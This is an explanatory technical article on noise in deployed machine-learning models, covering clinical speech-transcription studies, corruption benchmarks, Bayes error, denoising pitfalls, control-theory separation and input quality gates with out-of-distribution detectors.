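# Handling noisy inputs in deployed models: input filtering, noise-robust models and uncertainty-based risk control

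## Noise in a deployed model and the three places to act on it

Some inputs to a deployed machine-learning model are damaged or missing, such as a photograph taken through fog, speech recorded next to a humming machine, a temperature reading that never reached the server, or a word typed with two letters swapped. Engineers call this noise. They can reject or clean the input before it reaches the model, train the model so that noise changes its predictions less, or, after the model has made a prediction, estimate how likely it is to be wrong and limit what anyone does based on it.

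Ambient clinical scribes clearly show the whole path from sensor to decision. A microphone records a consultation, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a large language model turns the transcript into a structured medical note, sometimes with an urgency label. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of English speech, through this chain. They ran each one clean and then again with either steady background noise (offices, cafeterias, traffic) or other people talking. They kept the language model's settings fixed so that any difference in the note had to come from the noise.

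In one pair of transcripts, a patient's pain had lasted two hours in the clean version and two days in the noisy one, which makes an acute complaint look less urgent. In another, the recogniser dropped the "don't" from a sentence in which the patient denied seeing a circular rash, and the note then listed the rash as a finding. A sentence about taking metformin, a diabetes drug, appeared in a conversation about an aching ankle. Overall, steady noise added only 0.71 percentage points to the recogniser's error rate but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the notes by comparing each with a reference that physicians had checked. It ranked even some notes from clean recordings as unsafe, so the absolute level deserves some caution. The comparison between clean and noisy versions of the same conversation is more reliable because the same model graded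 both.

### What counts as noise

Noise here means accidental corruption of an input that hides or distorts information the task needs. It occurs at operation time, when people use the trained model. Whether something counts as noise depends on the task. Chatter from the waiting room is noise to a scribe, but it would be the signal for a system that estimates how many people are waiting.

The best-catalogued kinds of noise come from cameras. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, trace each kind to a physical cause. Low light produces random (Gaussian) variation in pixel values, the discrete nature of light produces shot noise, and bit errors corrupt scattered pixels. Blur comes from an unfocused lens or a moving camera, and weather adds fog, snow, and frost on the glass.

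The content of background sound matters as well as its loudness. A steady hum masks parts of the speech, whereas a second voice can add words to the transcript that nobody in the consultation said. Other inputs have different kinds of noise. In a draft standard on testing neural network robustness, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) lists power-line interference in heart traces and sensor degradation in connected devices, and suggests swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors.

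Readings can also be wrong or absent. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) mentions a miscalibrated sensor, a lost data connection and a gust of wind that disturbs a thermometer. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) classifies missing values separately from measurement noise. The distinction matters in practice because a missing value usually leaves a gap that software can detect and fill, while a wrong value inside the normal range looks like any other value.

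The literature often calls wrong labels in training data noise too, but they are a different problem. They damage the model itself and so affect its later predictions, whereas noise at operation time corrupts particular inputs and leaves the model unchanged. Fakour and colleagues cite reports that 8.0 to 38.5 percent of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt.

Noise is harder to distinguish from a lasting change in the kind of inputs, because the same blurred photograph counts as noise in one vocabulary and as shift in another. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Distant speech, a cheap microphone or a corrupted audio file all fall within its intended domain, whereas Austrian German falls outside it. For a classifier of cats and dogs, Fakour and colleagues put a blurred dog in a category called "domain shift", between a normal picture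 of a dog and a picture of a bird. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats weather, lighting and image compression as covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same.

A workable test for noise is whether a clean version of the same input exists that the model could have handled. A blurred picture of a dog passes this test, but a sentence in Austrian German does not, because nothing has corrupted it. The test doesn't settle cases such as a lens that stays scratched for a year, which adds noise to each picture and also changes the stream of pictures lastingly. The sensible remedy there may be a new lens. Heavy noise also fits less well under covariate shift, which assumes that inputs relate to answers in the same way as before. If fog turns a picture of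 a dog uniformly grey, the picture no longer determines the answer "dog".

Deliberate attacks differ from natural noise because an adversary chooses the corruption. Mohseni and colleagues follow engineering practice in separating safety hazards, which arise from natural disturbances, from security hazards, which an adversary creates on purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over the corruptions that occur, weighted by their frequency, and robustness to attack as accuracy under the worst small change that anyone could construct for that particular classifier. A model can therefore have high average accuracy and still do badly in the worst case. ISO's draft, however, includes resistance to both attacks and background noise under in-domain robustness, so an unqualified claim that a system is "robust" could refer to either.

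### From input to decision

Write x for the clean input, the one the system would have received without corruption, and y for the correct answer. Noise turns x into x̃ (read "x tilde"), the input that actually arrives. A filter g may alter it, a model f makes a prediction from the result, and a decision rule either acts on that prediction or abstains:

x → x̃ → g(x̃) → f(g(x̃)) → act or abstain

An input filter is any step g before the model that rejects noisy inputs or alters them to remove noise. A filter that only accepts or rejects inputs is a quality gate. One that replaces x̃ with an estimate of x is a denoiser, or an enhancer when the input is speech. Without a filter, g(x̃) = x̃.

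Work on f itself aims to make the model noise-robust, meaning that its accuracy falls little when its inputs are noisy. A common method is noise injection, which adds artificial noise to inputs during training. The system can also act after the model runs by using an uncertainty estimate, a number that measures how likely the prediction is to be wrong. The simplest decision rule abstains when this number exceeds a threshold. Abstaining usually means passing the case to a person or to a fallback, which is a safer action or a simpler component.

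In a system with several models, the chain repeats. For the scribe's recogniser, x̃ is the audio, and for the language model behind it, x̃ is the faulty transcript. At 5 dB, the heaviest noise in their test, Jiang and colleagues tried a safeguard that blanks high-stakes fields in the note unless the system can support them with an exact quotation from the raw transcript. It reduced unsafe notes, but it cannot catch the recogniser's error "two days", because those words are in the transcript.

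Different parties usually control the three places. The device maker chooses the sensor and much of the early processing. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, point out that audio reaches a scribe through the operating system, which often suppresses noise by default in a way designed for human listeners. A hospital may therefore be running a denoiser that nobody there chose. This is a concern because the denoiser the researchers tested made transcripts worse.

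The model developer controls training, so an operator who rents a finished model over the internet generally cannot make it more robust. The operator can still choose what goes in, adjust some settings and decide what to do with the output. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), the builders of a transcription system for breast cancer team meetings scored the background noise of each recording from 1 (very noisy) to 5 (clean), as a quality gate would, and used the score to choose between default and adjusted recogniser settings.

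The abstention threshold and the fallback are normally chosen by the operator, who knows the consequences of a mistake and whether a person is available to take over. ISO's draft allows an organisation to achieve robustness by organisational means, such as detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator, in which case the detection is what needs testing.

### Measuring noise and its effects

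Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and every further 10 dB means ten times as much signal relative to noise. Chondhekar and colleagues describe 10 dB as severe noise typical of busy clinical areas, 30 dB as moderate and 50 dB as mild. Jiang and colleagues use 15, 10 and 5 dB to cover the range from quiet clinics to chaotic emergency departments. Because the two studies describe noise levels differently, only the decibel values are worth comparing.

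Signal-to-noise ratios from different studies may not be directly comparable. In *MedSonor* (2026), a study of medical language models that take audio, the researchers scaled babble to 0.2 and 0.6 times the amplitude of the recording, which gives ratios of about 14.0 and 4.4 dB. All the models scored lower under the stronger noise. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 0.334 on clean audio, 0.255 with the weaker noise and 0.221 with the stronger. But the researchers computed the ratio over the whole recording, including pauses, while the teams of Jiang and Chondhekar computed it only where someone was speaking. If half a recording is silence and the noise is steady, the whole-recording ratio is about 3 dB lower for the same sound.

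Word error rate (WER) measures a transcript against what people said. With S wrong words, D missing words and I inserted words against a reference of N words,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

WER can exceed 100 percent because insertions count as errors. It also weights every word equally. In a 1,000-word consultation, losing the "don't" in front of a symptom adds 0.1 percentage points, the same as losing an "um". This largely explains how unsafe notes could nearly double while WER hardly changed. Chondhekar and colleagues correct for a different flaw by treating "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same words, so that differences in spelling do not count as errors.

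A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. For example, about 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. Noise can break this agreement if confidence stays high while accuracy falls. Ideally, as Fakour and colleagues describe, a model would assign higher uncertainty to the blurred dog than to a sharp picture, even when its answer is right.

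For a system that may abstain, coverage is the share of inputs on which it acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 photographs, acts on 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 5 percent. If it would also have been wrong on 60 of the 200 photographs it abstained on, its error rate without abstention would have been 10 percent. Neither number is very informative alone, since a system can reach a very low selective risk by abstaining on nearly every input.

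### Benchmarks with artificial corruption

Real noisy inputs seldom come with a clean version for comparison, so researchers mostly take clean inputs with known answers, corrupt them by formula and compare accuracy before and after. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this pattern for images with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these 75 corruptions because it is meant to test models on corruptions they were not trained on.

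The mean corruption error compares a model's errors on corrupted images with those of AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. For each of the 15 corruption types, the model's error rates over the five severities are added up and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9 against 43.5 percent). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error to measure how much corruption worsened each network's performance, they found negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet, so the lower score came mainly from better accuracy on clean images.

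Severity levels are not comparable across types of alteration. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images under 49 types of alteration. Of these, 42 were applied at three severities and seven were simply on or off, for a total of 133 settings. On one of the paper's two question sets, mild glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. How bad an alteration looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to how much it harms these models.

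Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without the image, which provides a baseline for judging the losses. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2 percent of that question set correctly with clean images and about 42 percent with none. The most damaging corruption lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, or roughly 63 percent of the gain from having the image. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, because the corruption often hides the object completely, and an error on such an image can hardly be blamed on the classifier.

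A benchmark average predicts performance in use only if the benchmark's mix of corruptions resembles the mix on site. ImageNet-C gives fog and bit errors equal weight, which suits neither a car nor an indoor camera. Adding noise to quiet recordings also leaves out how people raise their voices in a loud room. Still, testing with artificial noise is better than testing with none. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) notes that clinical recognisers are often evaluated in controlled conditions rather than in the noisy rooms where clinicians use them.

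### Related classifications

The work can be divided in other ways than before, in and after the model. Mohseni and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers and sorted techniques by engineering safety strategy: inherently safe design, better performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. Training against noise falls under performance and robustness. Uncertainty estimates fall under run-time detection, as do methods for spotting outlier inputs, which could also serve as a quality gate. Inherently safe design, which covers transparency, formal specification and proof, has no counterpart in the chain above. Mohseni and colleagues call it an open problem for models with high-dimensional inputs such as images.

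Conversely, their taxonomy has no category for cleaning accidentally corrupted inputs, and it covers little of what happens after the system detects a likely error. Both gaps follow from the decision to study only the learning algorithm. This is a significant limitation for handling noise, because the microphone and the person who takes over are often the parts an operator can change.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, into eight types of risk and found that the papers addressed "noise and outliers" most often. The search ended on 1 November 2023, so it misses the recent growth of work on language models. The category also includes mislabelled training data and outliers, and the search terms included "robust", a common word in papers on noise, which probably raised the count.

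## What noise destroys and what can be recovered

Sometimes the answer is still obvious from the noisy input, so the noise need not cause errors. When noise leaves more than one answer possible, even the best possible model will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians use the term Bayes error for the lowest error rate that any rule could reach from the inputs it receives. It depends only on the task and the noise, so a better model can approach it but cannot go below it.

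Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use the standard formula for a yes-or-no task. Let η be the probability that the answer is yes, given the noisy input x̃. The best rule answers yes when η is above one half, and its chance of being wrong is then the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging over all the inputs that arrive gives

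Bayes error = average of min(η, 1 − η)

### A sensor with two states

Suppose a sensor reports whether a valve is closed (x = −1) or open (x = +1). Both are equally likely, and the reading x̃ is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best rule is to answer "open" when the reading is above zero. It fails when the noise pushes the reading across zero, so

error = Φ(−1/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At σ = 0.5, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 dB, the error is 2.3 percent. At σ = 1, or 0 dB, it is 15.9 percent, and no amount of training or computing power will reduce it.

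Some readings are much more informative than others. At σ = 1, a reading of 2 leaves a 1.8 percent chance of error and a reading of 0.1 leaves 45 percent, so a system that can abstain should do so when the reading is near zero.

Nobody knows η for photographs or speech, so researchers have to estimate the Bayes error. One method is to ask many people to label each image and take the share who answer yes as η. Ushio and colleagues describe how this can fail on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, when its classes are sorted into two groups. About 50 people had labelled each test image, but the estimate from their answers was higher than the 0.05 percent error of an existing neural network. The Bayes error is the lowest error any model can achieve, so the estimate must have been too high.

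Ushio and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the labelling. The original labels effectively describe the full-size photographs, while the later annotators saw only the shrunken ones and were less sure. But the network also worked from the shrunken images, so most of the information must still have been in them. People's uncertainty about a degraded image is therefore a poor measure of how much information the degradation destroyed.

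Replacing people's answers with a calibrated model's confidence does not solve the problem either. If the correct answer is yes for half of all images, a model that outputs 50 percent for every image is perfectly calibrated, and the formula then gives a Bayes error of 50 percent however easy the images are.

### Why altering the input adds no information

A model that receives the noisy input x̃ could do anything that a model receiving the filtered input g(x̃) can do, by running the filter g as its first step. The best rule for x̃ is therefore at least as good as the best rule for g(x̃).

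This is one form of the data-processing inequality. The usual form concerns mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(y; x̃) ≥ I(y; g(x̃))

Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that, for tasks with two classes, no processing of the input lowers the Bayes error. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states the same result for decision risk, which can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. These limits apply however large the filter is. A large generative denoiser may turn a blurred number plate into a sharp one, but if the blur has left two digits equally likely, the sharp digit is a guess.

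A filter loses no information if x̃ can be worked out exactly from g(x̃), as when the filter multiplies each reading by 0.8. The two sides of the inequality are then equal. Rounding can lose information even when it doesn't increase the error on single readings. If the valve sensor rounds each reading to −1 or +1, that error stays at 15.9 percent, but the system that uses its output can no longer distinguish 0.1 from 2.

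### Bringing in more information

Repeated readings lower the Bayes error because they give the system information that x̃ alone doesn't contain. Averaging n readings with independent noise reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√n. Four readings at σ = 1 therefore do as well as one reading at σ = 0.5, and the error drops from 15.9 percent to 2.3 percent.

The order of the steps affects the error. If the sensor rounds each of the four readings before the system takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random, the error is 6.8 percent. Rounding discards the information about which readings were close to the rounding threshold.

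It matters even more that the noise in each reading is independent. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from a vibrating pipe that affects all four readings alike. The error is then 10.3 percent, and even an unlimited number of readings would not bring it below 7.9 percent. Ten photographs taken through the same dirty lens likewise share noise that taking more photographs would not remove.

A second sensor helps in the same way, if the system weights it properly. If one valve sensor has σ = 1 and another has σ = 0.5, weighting each in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance (0.2 and 0.8) gives an error of 1.3 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the better sensor alone. A plain average of the two gives 3.7 percent, which is worse than using only the better sensor.

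### Helping a model that uses its input badly

The inequality compares the best possible rules, and real models fall short of those. The clearest case is a model trained on clean inputs that receives noisy ones. A filter that makes the inputs look more like the training data can help the model a great deal without adding any information about the answer. Turgeman and Tirer regard this benefit as obvious and ask whether a filter can help even when the model was trained on equally noisy inputs.

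Their theoretical model extends the valve sensor example to many dimensions. Each input is a list of d numbers with Gaussian noise in every number, and the two classes have different average lists. The classifier estimates both averages from its training examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer one. It reaches the Bayes error with unlimited training data, but with limited data, mistakes in estimating the d averages for each class add to the error.

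The filter in Turgeman and Tirer's proof reduces the list from d numbers to k while keeping the whole difference between the classes, so the classifier has fewer averages to estimate. With d = 2,000, k = 1,000, 10,000 training examples divided equally between the classes, and a Bayes error of 22.7 percent, their formula gives an error of about 26.0 percent without the filter and 24.5 percent with it. The filter recovers some of the accuracy lost through lack of data but does not change the Bayes error.

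Filtering requires knowing which directions to keep, but the filter can learn them from unlabelled examples. This is often a practical advantage because unlabelled recordings and photographs are much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

Turgeman and Tirer then tested real networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same level of Gaussian noise in training and testing. They trained a denoiser on 15,000 clean, unlabelled images that the classifier never saw. Denoising reduced the classifier's errors. As they added labelled training images, the relative benefit grew and then shrank, which matches the theory. A denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results. Converting the images into a compact numerical code helped more than denoising did, which suggests that an input can be easier to classify without looking clean to a person.

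### A linear case where filter and robust model coincide

Suppose the task is to report the true value itself, so y = x. The values average 0 with variance 1, the noise is independent of them with variance 0.25, and the model multiplies its input by a slope a. Its mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + 0.25a²

The first term is the error from getting the slope wrong, and the second is the noise that passes through the model. A model trained on clean inputs learns a = 1, while one trained on noisy inputs learns a = 0.8 because the second term penalizes steep slopes. Noise injection works the same way in this case.

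| Slope | Squared error on noisy inputs | Squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

An engineer can get the second row's results without retraining the model. A filter that multiplies the input by 0.8 in front of the slope-1 model produces exactly the same outputs as the slope-0.8 model. Using that filter with the slope-0.8 model corrects for the same noise twice, which lowers the combined slope to 0.64 and raises the error on noisy inputs to 0.23.

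The table also shows how much worse the robust model does on clean inputs. If only some inputs are noisy and the system can't detect which, slope 0.8 is better than slope 1 only when more than 44 percent of them are noisy. If the system can detect the noisy inputs, the filter has a practical advantage, since software can switch it off for a clean input while the slope is fixed in the trained model.

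### A case where cleaning misleads the classifier

The equivalence no longer holds when the answer depends on x in a more complex way. Suppose a machine part sits to the left (x = −1), in the centre (x = 0) or to the right (x = +1), with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The label is 1 only when the part is in the centre. The noise has σ = 1, and the sensor reads x̃ = 0.

The probability of each position is proportional to how common it is multiplied by how likely it is to produce this reading. A reading of 0 is 0.607 times as likely from either side position as from the centre. The products are 0.243 for the left, 0.200 for the centre and 0.243 for the right. Dividing by their sum gives the centre a probability of about 0.29, so the best answer is label 0.

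A denoiser that minimises squared error returns the posterior mean, the average of the possible positions weighted by these probabilities. By symmetry this average is 0. Given a 0, a classifier trained on clean data outputs label 1, because 0 always meant the centre in its training data, even though the part is more than twice as likely to be at one of the sides as at the centre.

The damage extends beyond this one reading. Suppose the classifier assigns label 1 whenever its input is within 0.5 of zero. It is wrong 31.7 percent of the time on raw readings and 38.9 percent of the time on denoised ones, even though the denoiser more than halves the squared error of the readings. This happens because the posterior mean pulls uncertain readings towards the middle, where the classifier assigns label 1. At this noise level, no rule does better than always assigning label 0, which is wrong 20 percent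 of the time.

The classifier receives the estimate without its uncertainty. If the sensor had been accurate to σ = 0.1, a reading of 0 would have made the centre practically certain, but the denoiser would still have returned 0. Retraining the classifier on denoised readings would solve the problem if σ never changed, but if σ varies, the classifier also needs σ as an input.

Other kinds of estimate can fail too. The most probable position has the right label here, but it would not if three positions had probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and only the last two shared a label. The shared label would have probability 0.6, while the most probable position would have the other label.

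Missing values raise the same problem, and statisticians have studied them in more detail. Imputation fills each gap with the best estimate from the other fields, and a model that is optimal for complete records then makes the prediction. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that combining the ideal imputation with the ideal model is generally not optimal. The result differs from the optimal prediction by roughly half the curvature of the model's function times the remaining variance of the missing value. If the target is x² and the best estimate of x is 3 with variance 1, the correct prediction is 10, but this method gives 9. If the function is linear, it has no curvature and the method gives the optimal prediction.

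*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives an example with two inputs in which the target depends on the square of the second. Replacing a missing second input with the first works perfectly if the two are always equal, but fails if they are only approximately equal.

Retraining helps here too. Le Morvan and colleagues show that, for almost any way of filling the gaps, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the filled-in records reaches the optimum with enough data. However, the function it has to learn may contain sudden jumps, which make it hard to learn from limited data. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) adds the condition, proved for the case where one input may be missing, that the model's inputs must reveal whether the value was filled in. Adding a column that marks the gaps is an easy way to guarantee this.

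For noisy inputs, the counterpart of that column is a measure of how reliable each value is. In *Unified Uncertainties*, Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024) give a network the mean and variance of each input and compare two ways of carrying the variance through to the output. The first draws random inputs around the mean and runs the network on each. The second uses the network's slopes at the mean to calculate how much the output would vary, which takes much less computation.

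On an artificial two-class problem, the method that needs less computation kept a cleaner boundary between the classes, but its estimate of the uncertainty due to the input hardly rose as the noise increased. Its central prediction is also the network's output at the mean, so in the machine-part case it would still predict label 1. Averaging the classifier's predictions over positions drawn with their correct probabilities would instead give label 1 a probability of 0.29.

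### Estimating first and acting second

Control engineers face a similar question when they steer a rocket or a chemical plant from noisy measurements. They would like to estimate the system's state and then act as if the estimate were true, a policy called certainty equivalence. Under the separation principle, this policy is optimal when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the objective to be minimized is quadratic, a sum of squared deviations from the goal and squared control effort.

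The best action is then u = Kx̂, as Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) set out in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*. Here x̂ is the estimate of the state from a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction from the previous estimate. K is the same factor an engineer would use if the state were fully visible, so separate teams can design the estimator and the controller.

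The reason is visible in one dimension. The part of the cost that the action can influence is proportional to (u − Kx)², and its average over the possible states is

(u − Kx̂)² + K²Σ

where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. Choosing u = Kx̂ makes the first term zero. The second term is the price of uncertainty, and the argument works only if no action can change it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why none can: the known action shifts the true state and the estimate equally, so it cancels out of the error.

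The linear case above is a single step of this kind with K = 1. The filter outputs x̂ = 0.8x̃, the slope-1 model takes x̂ as input, and Σ is the remaining error, 0.20.

Gaussian noise seems to matter least of the three conditions. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves the principle for a starting state with any distribution and attributes the result to linearity and quadratic cost. Georgiou and Lindquist also extend it to other kinds of noise, replacing the Kalman estimate with the conditional mean. In both cases, the estimate becomes harder to compute.

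The machine part example violates the other two conditions. Its label changes abruptly as x changes, and a wrong label incurs the same loss however close the estimate was. Most classifiers violate these conditions too, so the separation principle does not generally justify putting a denoiser in front of a classifier.

Separation can also fail when an unknown quantity multiplies the action. Suppose a controller must bring a state from 1 to 0, and an action u changes the state by bu, where b has mean 1 and variance 1. If the controller treats b as exactly 1, it chooses u = −1, and the expected squared deviation from 0 is 1, the same as if it did nothing. If it accounts for the variance, it chooses u = −0.5, and the expected squared deviation falls to 0.5. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls this "cautious" control, because the controller takes smaller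 actions when b is more uncertain.

Some actions change how well the sensor works. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example where the noise variance is 1 + x², so the sensor gets noisier as x moves away from 0. Staying at 0 reduces the variance of the estimate from 2 to 0.67, while moving to 2 reduces it only to 1.43. A controller that uses only its current estimate ignores this difference.

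Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, construct a more extreme case. The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, but the action also scales the sensor's sensitivity. The standard controller can choose the action that reduces this sensitivity to zero. For a two-step problem, they prove that when it does, its action is a local maximum of the cost if the measurement noise is low enough. In their simulations, the standard controller was still optimal when its action was far from the one that reduces the sensitivity to zero.

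*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) shows that certainty equivalence can hold even when an action affects the estimate. Acting on the estimate can still be the best choice at a given step, as long as the expected future cost does not depend on the action. The issue arises for a robot that could move closer or a scribe that could ask the patient to repeat a sentence, but hardly arises for a classifier sorting incoming photographs, since its answer does not affect the next photograph. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) gives the example of a physician choosing between treating a patient now and ordering a test first.

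A more general form of separation still holds. The estimator passes on the whole probability distribution of the state, and the controller chooses its action from that. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, the distribution is Gaussian, so its mean and variance describe it completely. Even so, there is generally no closed formula for the best policy. For a foggy photograph, the distribution would cover every scene that could lie behind the fog, so a practical system has to use a summary, such as a cleaned image with an error estimate or a few plausible versions.

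## Refusing poor inputs before the model sees them

A quality gate measures a few properties of each input and compares them with limits to determine whether the model should run. This can prevent unreliable predictions, although it adds no information to a noisy input. In a clinic, it can also prompt a nurse to retake a poor photograph while the patient is still there.

### From measurement to decision

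The checks that need the least computation confirm that a file is complete, that no values are missing and that every reading is within the sensor's range. For a photograph, the average pixel value gives the brightness. Blur weakens the differences between neighbouring pixels, so adding up those differences gives a rough score for sharpness.

SNR is harder to measure because the gate never receives the clean signal. For speech, software can measure the noise power in the pauses and subtract it from the power while someone is talking. If the power is 11 units during speech and 1 unit in the pauses, the speech has about 10 units and the SNR is 10 dB. This works for a steady hum, but if a second person talks only while the patient talks, the pauses stay quiet and the estimate is too high.

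Two kinds of noise can also mask each other. Grain adds false edges to a photograph and blur removes real ones, so a photograph with both may have a normal number of edges. One alternative is to train the gate on examples. In *Attention-Based Preprocessing Framework for Improving Rare Transient Classification*, Sheng, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 30,639 good and 726 bad telescope images to output the probability that an image is good. The bad images had missing pixels, damaged rows or extreme values. An earlier version used only 2,207 images, which were not representative enough in practice.

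The gate passes an input to the model if it is within all the limits. Otherwise, it can request a new input, or reject the input and leave the case to the fallback. Requesting a new image helps when refocusing the camera can fix the blur, but not when a cataract is the cause.

Sometimes staff can fix the cause of a poor input. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a clinic that screened 1,052 patients for diabetic eye disease. When a photograph was ungradable, its protocol was to dilate the pupil with eye drops and take another for the software to analyse. For faulty sensors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists adjusting the sensor's settings or switching to a backup. Sheng and colleagues' software searches up to five earlier images of the same patch of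 sky for a good one.

### Setting the limits

Engineers usually set a limit by measuring a property on inputs they trust and choosing a value that excludes a small share of them, such as 1 percent. That share is the expected false refusal rate if the inputs in use resemble the trusted ones. False refusals accumulate across checks, so four independent checks that each refuse 1 percent of good inputs together refuse 3.9 percent.

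Developers cannot tell from good inputs alone how many bad ones will pass. Suppose a blur score averages 0 for usable photographs and 2 for unusable ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the gate refuses any photograph that scores above a set limit.

| Limit | Usable photographs refused | Unusable photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |

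Moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Only a measurement that separates the two groups better can reduce both.

When bad inputs are rare, most refusals may be mistaken. If 50 of every 1,000 photographs are unusable, a filter set at the middle limit refuses about 48 usable photographs and 32 unusable ones.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting an unusable photograph does nine times as much harm as refusing a usable one, the gate should refuse any photograph with more than a 10 percent chance of being unusable. Sheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 after plotting the share of bad images that the gate caught and the share of flagged images that were bad. They could tolerate many false alarms because their software tries to replace or repair flagged images instead of discarding them.

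Whether an input is usable also depends on the model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy, which fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 percent at 3 and 37.9 percent at 4. An operator who needs 80 percent accuracy could set the limit at about 2, while one who needs 90 percent would need a lower limit. This method requires labelled images and a new test for every new model, but it bases the limit on the model's errors rather than on how the images look.

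### Stated conditions and unfamiliar inputs

Limits can also come from an operational design domain, a specification in which engineers of cars and aircraft write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as clear daylight or a certain range of distances. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that simple rules are usually enough to check these conditions, and that an authority can verify and certify such rules. The checks often use data from sensors other than the one feeding the model, such as a satellite positioning receiver. They can therefore miss noise in the model's input altogether, for example when an aircraft is where it should be but has a dirty camera lens.

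An out-of-distribution detector instead looks for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each input with the training data. Its designers don't have to list in advance what might go wrong, but "unlike the training data" is a much vaguer criterion than "more than three nautical miles from the runway".

The two checks can disagree about the same image. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in LARD, a collection of synthetic runway views, met their stated landing conditions. They removed the rest before training. A detector fitted to the whole collection would have accepted those 4,300 or more images even though they fell outside the conditions.

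### A nearest-neighbour detector

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a detector that needs only a trained network and its training images:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output layer.
2. Divide each list by its length, so that every image becomes a point at distance 1 from the origin.
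3. Do the same for the new image and measure its distance to every training point.
4. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest.
5. Refuse the image if this distance is above a limit λ.

When k is greater than 1, a single odd training image is not enough to make a similar input count as familiar. To set the limit λ, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same k-th distance for each of n reference examples, sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position n × (1 − α). With 10,000 examples and α = 0.05, λ is the 9,500th distance, and 5 percent of the reference examples have larger distances.

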